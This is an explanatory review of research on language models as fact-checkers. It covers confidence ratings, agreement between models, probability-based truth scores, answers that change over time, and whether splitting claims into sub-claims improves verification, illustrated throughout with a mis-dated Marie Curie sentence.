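The models' average confidence was about 9 out of 10. If that means 90%, they were overconfident by at least 13 points on the exact label. But the prompt defined 10 only as "fully certain" and didn't tie the scale to percentages. If neighbouring labels counted as correct, the upper limit on the models' accuracy would rise above 90%, and they could be well calibrated.

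Confidence did help identify the disputed claims when Lenz looked at the least confident of the five models. The groups in this table overlap, except for the first.

| Lowest confidence among the five models | Claims | Any disagreement | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or lower | 149 | 86% | 54% |
| 7 or higher | 848 | 59% | 18% |
| 9 or higher | 451 | 36% | 3% |
| 10 | 126 | 9% | 0% |

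When every model rated its confidence at 9 or 10, serious disagreement was rare. Someone who asks only one model can't see the other models' ratings, and Lenz concludes that a single model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the others would agree. That may be right, but a direct test would measure how often the panel disagreed at each level of one model's confidence, and the study doesn't report this.

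A rating of 9 also means different things from different models. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 for the verdicts and 0.44 for the confidence ratings. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for data that people intend to rely on, so the verdicts fell just short. Gemini gave a confidence rating of 10 for 69% of its answers, compared with 18% for Claude.

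Gemini also gave 24 answers the lowest confidence rating, 1, and gave no answer a rating from 2 to 7. All 24 verdicts were "true" or "false". Gemini may have been reporting that these verdicts were guesses, keeping its doubt separate from the claim's degree of truth. But the panel disagreed no more often on those claims than on the rest, so Gemini may instead have misused the scale.

Agreement among the models doesn't prove they are right either. They can share gaps in their training or find the same mistaken web page, so all five can wrongly accept 1921. Lenz itself warns against treating the majority view as the truth. It also has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on one model.

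### Criticism of the first version

The August study revised a version from May 2026, in which the models chose between "true", "mostly true", "misleading" and "false". They were given no definitions and could not explain their answers. *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact-checks*, a LessWrong forum post on the results, reported that at least one model dissented, or no majority formed, on 67% of claims. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on 34% of claims. According to the post, only one label can be correct per claim, so any disagreement means that at least one model is wrong.

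Readers on another forum, Hacker News, objected to the labels. In kostaj's thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, the programmer Simon Willison argued that including "mostly true" and "misleading" weakened the result. His example was the claim that all almonds are grown in California, which one model called misleading and the rest called false. Those verdicts don't show that the models disagreed about where almonds grow. Another commenter pointed out that the labels overlapped, since a misleading claim can be either true or false.

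Lenz responded by replacing "misleading" with "mixed" and "mostly false", defining all five labels, and asking for reasons before the verdict. This fixed the worst problem, because "misleading" does not belong on a scale of accuracy. But "mixed" still overlaps with its neighbouring labels, and the new version still assumes that one label is correct or most nearly correct. The small fall in disagreement, from 67% to 63%, doesn't show how much the definitions helped, because Lenz also changed the models, the claims and the number of labels.

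### Scores that rise in the right order

A model can also rate claims on a continuous scale, which avoids the boundaries between labels. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* used GPT-5.4 mini to score about 2.6 million posts on X (formerly Twitter). The model gave each post only a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for more misleading posts. To test the scores, the researchers had both GPT-5.4 mini and the full-sized GPT-5.4 score 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated.

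| PolitiFact rating | Claims | Average score, GPT-5.4 mini | Average score, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Both models' average scores rise in the right order, so the scores give some indication of how false a claim is. But true claims should score close to 0, and GPT-5.4 mini gave them an average of 0.66, which is why it misjudged so many of them.

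The averages also hide how widely individual scores varied. GPT-5.4's scores for "Mostly True" claims averaged 0.55, but their standard deviation was about 0.34, judging by the published margin of error. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the model must have scored many of these claims close to 0 or 1. A single score of 0.55 would therefore be weak evidence that a claim is mostly true.

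The same score can also lead to opposite conclusions because each model has its own cut-off. The researchers set it at 0.742 for GPT-5.4 and 0.86 for GPT-5.4 mini, so a score of 0.80 counts as misleading only from GPT-5.4. They chose both cut-offs using the same PolitiFact claims on which they then measured accuracy, so the results may look slightly better than they should. On a separate set of 200 posts labelled by student assistants, GPT-5.4 mini did about as well as before, with a macro F1 of 0.73.

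The score's main weakness for altered claims is that it combines different kinds of fault. The prompt lists factual errors, missing context, outdated information, unverified claims and satire that readers might take literally. A wrong year and a missing fact could therefore produce the same score. Uncertainty could also affect the score, because the model had no search access and no separate way to report uncertainty.

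### Truth scores from a model's own probabilities

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tried to obtain a calibrated probability of truth without asking the model for a verdict. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, based on what comes before it. The method measures how probable the claim is after an introduction describing a factual statement, and again after one describing a non-factual statement. If these probabilities are $q_1$ and $q_0$, the evidence that the claim is true is

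$$E = \log q_1 - \log q_0.$$

The method then adjusts for the share of claims expected to be true, $\pi$, and converts the result to a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi})}}.$$

Suppose a claim is three times as probable after the factual introduction. If half of all claims are true, the claim has a 75% chance of being true. If only a tenth are true, the chance falls to 25%. (In practice, the researchers also divided the evidence by the length of the claim and averaged it over five pairs of introductions.)

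The subtraction is meant to remove influences unrelated to truth. A sentence with a rare surname is improbable after either introduction, so the surname's effect should largely cancel out. Srey and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the calibration error tightens as the errors in the two probabilities track each other more closely. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the expected share of true claims is correct.

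They tested the method on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, using small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families with up to 14 billion parameters. The table compares the method with asking the model whether each statement is true and measuring how strongly the model favours "true" over "false". Lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better.

| Language | Calibration error, new method | Calibration error, asking | Discrimination, new method | Discrimination, asking |
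|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.236 | 0.778 | 0.744 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.163 | 0.581 | 0.640 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.163 | 0.601 | 0.628 |
| Average of all eight | 0.115 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 0.694 |

The new method was better calibrated on average but no better at telling true statements from false ones. Its calibration errors were lowest in Hindi and Thai, where its discrimination was also weakest. Its scores in those languages clustered near 0.5, much like those of a useless model that always answers "50%". A cruder score, based only on the probability the model assigns to the sentence, had a lower calibration error than the new method in six of the eight languages, but its average discrimination was only 0.57.

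The method's calibration also depends on knowing what share of the claims are false. The method assumed an even split, and its calibration error rose from about 0.1 on balanced data to about 0.4 on the most lopsided mix. Supplying the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04, without changing how well the method separated true claims from false ones. A developer checking ordinary text, where altered claims may be rare, would seldom know that share in advance.

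Srey and colleagues tested only short statements that were either true or false, so their results don't show how the method would score a mostly correct one. In the Curie sentence, the accurate words should raise the evidence for truth and "1921" should lower it. These effects could cancel and leave a score near 0.5, which a model with no relevant knowledge should also produce. The method is designed to estimate the probability of truth, and a user couldn't tell from the score that one date was wrong.

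### Answers that change from day to day

Lenz ran each claim only once per model, so some of the disagreement it found may come from models that would have answered differently on another try. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined this kind of instability in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning a chatbot should give materially the same answer over time and when a user rewords the question.

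Models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. The summary doesn't give a rate for changed answers, and 22 questions are too few to estimate one for chatbots in general.

Some of the other errors resemble mixed claims. Several models described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, so the answer was wrong for readers elsewhere in the country. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current. A figure that was correct last year can make an answer wrong in one detail, much as 1921 does in the Curie sentence.

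A model's answer can improve over time if the model finds better information, but a published correction doesn't guarantee improvement. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times.

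## Splitting a claim into parts before judging it

A single truth score for the Curie sentence mixes the support for its accurate parts with the evidence against 1921. A more direct remedy is to split the sentence into sub-claims, statements that a model can check separately, and give each one its own verdict. Many automatic fact-checkers already do this, but it isn't clear that splitting helps. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) noted in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some studies had found that splitting improved performance and others had found that it reduced it. Later trials have also had mixed results.

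### The procedure

For the Curie sentence, a typical system would work like this:

1. Split the sentence. A language model turns it into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" and "She won in Chemistry in 1921".
2. Make each part understandable alone. The chemistry part becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921", since a search for "she won in Chemistry" would find little.
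3. Find evidence for each part, such as the Nobel Prize website's physics and chemistry pages.
4. Judge each part against its own evidence. The physics part is right and the chemistry part is wrong.
5. Combine the verdicts into one for the whole sentence.

Splitting a claim can lose the detail that is wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) measured how many names, numbers and dates survived when models split 100 compound sentences written in the style of social media posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B kept all of them, Qwen3 8B kept about 97%, and the small Phi-3-mini kept 94%. If the only error in a sentence is "1921" and the model drops it, every remaining part is true, and even a perfect checker would accept the sentence.

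Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that rewriting a part so that it stands alone resolves references but doesn't settle which period, population or measure the claim is about. For example, "Unemployment is at its lowest level in half a century" needs no rewriting, but a checker still has to know which measure of unemployment the speaker meant.

### Strict and proportional verdicts

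Under the strict rule, a claim is true only if every part is true. Under the proportional rule, the claim's score is the share of its parts that the evidence supports. If $v_i$ is 1 for a supported part and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ parts

$$\text{strict} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n, \qquad \text{proportional} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

The Curie sentence scores 0 ("false") under the strict rule and 0.5 ("half true") under the proportional rule, although the verdicts on its parts are the same.

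The proportional score also depends on how the system splits the sentence. Suppose it produces four parts: Curie won the physics prize, she won it in 1903, she won the chemistry prize, and she won it in 1921. The score rises to 0.75.

Trivial parts push the score up further. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used splitting prompt called FActScore produced statements such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". In an example from *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025), GPT-4o split a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team had lost all their international matches, and one of the parts was "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team". This extra part makes a false claim score as half true under the proportional rule, but does no harm under the strict rule unless the checker wrongly rejects it.

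Some systems turn the proportional score back into a yes-or-no verdict. If the cut-off is one half, a five-part claim with one false part scores 0.8 and passes, even when the checker has judged every part correctly. A different kind of average can prevent this. For long texts, Magomere and colleagues combined the checker's confidence in each part using a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. With confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is about 0.73 and the harmonic mean about 0.17.

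### How errors add up

Under the strict rule, one mistaken verdict on a part is enough to sink a true claim. Let $d$ be the chance that the checker catches a false part and $f$ the chance that it wrongly flags a true one. If exactly one of the $n$ parts is false and the checker's errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{altered claim rejected}) = 1-(1-d)(1-f)^{n-1},$$

$$P(\text{only the false part flagged}) = d\,(1-f)^{n-1}.$$

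For a claim whose parts are all true,

$$P(\text{true claim rejected}) = 1-(1-f)^{n}.$$

The table uses a checker that catches 90% of false parts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones.

| Parts | Altered claim rejected | Only the false part flagged | True claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 92% | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 94% | 57% | 40% |

With five parts, the detection rate is 2 points higher than the checker's 90%, but only because the checker sometimes misses the false part and wrongly rejects the claim because of a true one. In another 17% of cases, it finds the false part but also flags at least one true part, so the user sees an accurate statement marked as wrong.

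The 23% false-alarm rate is the bigger problem. If 5% of five-part claims were altered, only about 18% of the claims this checker rejected would be altered. To wrongly reject no more than 5% of true five-part claims, it could flag no more than about 1% of true parts.

Real errors probably aren't independent, because one misleading article can affect several parts of the same claim. Clustered errors would result in fewer true claims being misjudged than the table suggests.

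### Matching evidence to each part

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested splitting on 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. An older GPT model split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators then labelled each one true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3 14B judged whether each whole rumour was true or false.

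| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| The same, plus the annotators' verdicts on the sub-claims | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The same, plus the annotators' verdicts on the sub-claims | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when the evidence matches each sub-claim and the verdicts on the sub-claims are reliable. The only clear gain came when the model received annotators' verdicts on the sub-claims, so people had already done most of the checking. When the model had matched evidence but not those verdicts, it scored slightly lower than when it judged the claim whole.

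When the researchers replaced the annotators' verdicts with Qwen's own, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence. That is above the 0.564 for whole claims, but the score varied by about 0.04 between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. With all the evidence repeated for each sub-claim, the score fell to 0.434.

Splitting without matched evidence didn't help on other subjects either. On 1,181 claims from a large fact-checking collection, it lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it made little difference.

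Qwen judged the sub-claims much less accurately than the calculation assumed. It caught 31% of the false ones, rather than 90%, and only 28% of its "false" verdicts were right. The published rates imply that it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the other sub-claims, rather than 5%. At those rates, a strict checker would reject about 72% of altered five-part claims and 67% of true ones, so a rejection would be almost no evidence that a claim had been altered. Rumours about unfolding events are unusually hard to check, and a stronger model should do far better on settled facts.

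Akhter and colleagues also argue that a checker does less damage by answering "unverified" than by guessing wrong, but their evidence for this is weak. A more cautious model withheld judgement on 35% of sub-claims, compared with Qwen's 16%, yet the two models' final scores with matched evidence were about the same (0.584 and 0.596). The cautious model also caught only 4% of the false sub-claims.

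### How finely to split

The best size for a sub-claim seems to depend on the model checking it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, merged single facts into claims containing two, four, eight or sixteen facts and measured how confident several small models were in judging them. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on single facts, while a version of the older T5 model was most confident on groups of four.

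They then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it whenever the checker's confidence rose. On claims from the search service Perplexity that each contained two or four facts, this raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points compared with four fixed splitting prompts.

Lu and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy on claims from ChatGPT as negligible. On four-fact claims, the trained program scored below all four fixed prompts in each of three setups. When the checker had retrieved evidence, for example, the program scored 65% and the fixed prompts scored 81% to 89%. Rewarding confidence had made the checker more confident than it was with any of the fixed prompts, without making its verdicts more accurate.

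Several of the fixed prompts had exactly the same accuracy, 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 39.2% on Perplexity's. The most likely explanation is that the checker was rejecting every claim, which would make its accuracy equal to the share of claims that were false. A weak checker would tend to do this under the strict rule.

Magomere and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to split text into sub-claims, rewarding it for well-formed sub-claims and correct final verdicts. The next table compares this method with others across six test settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

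| Splitting method | Average number of parts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| Lu and colleagues' trained program | 1.7 | 64.7% |

The methods that produced about eight parts did best, but the methods also differ in other ways, and the right number of parts must depend on the length of the text.

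The results for Lu and colleagues' program show the risk of splitting too little. With this program, the checker accepted 94% of the supported long answers from Microsoft's Copilot but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search is more likely to find evidence against the false part of a mixed text if the system isolates that part first. If so, the error in an altered claim would be especially easy to miss, because nearly everything else in the claim is accurate.

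Their own model caught 50% of the unsupported Copilot answers but accepted only 61% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy on those answers was about 56%, compared with 51% for Lu and colleagues' program. It caught more errors mostly because it rejected more answers, both supported and unsupported.

### Judging the whole claim with reasoning

Zheng and Lee argue against splitting. They say a model that reasons step by step already goes through the key facts in a claim, so a separate splitting stage only adds opportunities for error. Their most useful evidence is a comparison of the same checker's macro F1 scores on whole claims and on split ones, using MiniCheck-7B with the correct evidence supplied.

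| Claims | Judged whole | Split first |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text and tables | 0.895 | 0.857 |
| Facts linked across two articles | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Facts linked across three articles | 0.717 | 0.617 |
| Facts linked across four articles | 0.670 | 0.531 |
| COVID-19 | 0.556 | 0.495 |

Splitting lowered every score, and the loss was larger for claims with more linked facts. These claims have more parts that the checker can wrongly reject and more links that splitting can break. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

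Zheng and Lee then trained Llama 3 8B to judge claims without splitting them. They gave GPT-4o the correct verdicts and had it write explanations for the Llama model to imitate. Next, the Llama model wrote an argument for each possible verdict on a claim, and they trained it further to prefer the argument for the correct verdict. On the claims that link four articles, it scored 0.830, compared with 0.796 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 0.735 for GPT-4o.

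The trained model had trained on other claims from the same dataset, so this comparison isn't a fair test of checking claims whole against splitting them. On unfamiliar datasets, its scores were closer to GPT-4o's, slightly higher on VitaminC and slightly lower on a collection of claims mostly written by language models. Most of the gain came from the training, because reasoning alone didn't help. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step left its average score unchanged, and the same request lowered the untrained Llama model's score from 0.709 to 0.678.

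Two other trials also give little reason to split claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's performance when it judged claims in parts under the strict rule, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), turning numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions drew the model towards side issues. All these trials used models that are now old. Newer models may do more of this checking unprompted, in which case splitting would help them less.

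### True parts that make a false whole

Splitting can also lose the connection between a claim's parts. For example, a careless split of the altered claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" gives "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903". Both parts are true, so the strict rule accepts the full claim even though it is false.

Splitting a claim can remove a causal link in the same way. *CREDENCE* splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one statement about the crash and one about the website. This split gets full marks on the paper's tests for single-fact statements and preserved details, but it loses the claim that the crash caused the outage. Both statements would still be true if something else had taken the website down.

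Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested an especially rigid kind of splitting. Their system broke each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then looked for evidence on each. On 1,000 claims from the FEVER dataset, this lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%, partly because splitting lost the connections between the parts and partly because a fragment such as a date is hard to judge on its own.

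One reply to the objection is to put the claim back together before giving a verdict. Dey and Collomosse kept the passages the system had found for each part but had the model check its verdict against the full claim. Gemma's accuracy recovered to 78.7%. Across the ten model-dataset combinations where splitting had reduced accuracy, this step recovered about 53% of the loss.

Judging the claim directly was still more accurate in eight of the twelve combinations, but the repaired method often supported its verdicts with better evidence. When Gemma called a FEVER claim supported, the evidence it cited implied the claim 59% of the time, compared with 50% under direct judgement.

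*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses sub-claims only to search for evidence. Take the paper's example, a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One document might mention one acquisition, another document the other, and a third the healthcare strategy, so only the three together support the claim. VeriTrail collects sentences that bear on the claim or any of its sub-claims, then judges the whole claim against all of them. Judging the whole claim preserves the meaning of its parts together, but the verdict "not fully supported" doesn't show which part failed, so the user has to find it in the model's explanation.

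A system can also turn the connection into a separate sub-claim, such as "The database crash caused the website to go offline". The model that Magomere and colleagues trained has to identify causes, time order and similar relations before it splits a sentence, and TRACER does something similar for conclusions that a speaker only implies. The extra sub-claim gives the checker another chance to make a mistake, but without it the checker wouldn't examine the causal claim.

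### Better detection or a stricter threshold

If splitting raises the detection rate, the checker may have become better at finding errors or just more likely to reject any claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, offer a way to tell these apart. They wrote scientific claims in which the evidence supports the main point but a less prominent part is false. The table gives results for claims about clinical trial reports when the checker was not told to split each claim.

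| Model | Ordinary false claims rejected | Claims with a less prominent error rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 74% | 86% |

Every model missed more errors when the main point was right. The researchers then told Gemini 3 Flash to list the sub-claims and apply the strict rule. It caught more of the less prominent errors but also rejected more true claims. When they combined splitting with a lenient rule, which accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it, Gemini became more permissive than it had been without any instructions.

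Splitting claims thus strengthened the effect of whichever rule came with it. All of Gemini's results lay on a single curve, along which fewer missed errors meant more false alarms, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5's result. Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that the instructions moved the threshold for rejecting a claim but did not make the model better at telling true claims from false ones.

That conclusion may not hold for every altered claim. Many of the errors in this test can be detected only by combining several findings, and listing the relevant findings separately didn't consistently help. A wrong year, however, contradicts a single sentence of evidence, so a model that checks the year separately has a better chance of detecting the error.

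### From a rejected claim to a flagged detail

Even if splitting a claim doesn't improve detection, it can make the answer more useful, but only if the system shows the user its verdict on each part. If a program splits the Curie sentence, finds the chemistry part false and prints "false", it still rejects the whole claim. Printing "50% supported" instead changes the score but doesn't show which part is wrong.

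The trials provide little evidence about how often such flags would be right, because they mostly score the verdict on the whole text. The closest evidence is Akhter and colleagues' results for individual sub-claims, where fewer than three in ten of Qwen's "false" verdicts were correct.

A correct verdict on a part can also be too coarse to locate the error. If the checker labels "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" false, the user still doesn't know whether the prize or the year is wrong. The checker could show which by marking the exact words or by checking an overlapping sub-claim. If "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is true and the same statement with "in 1921" is false, the year must be wrong.
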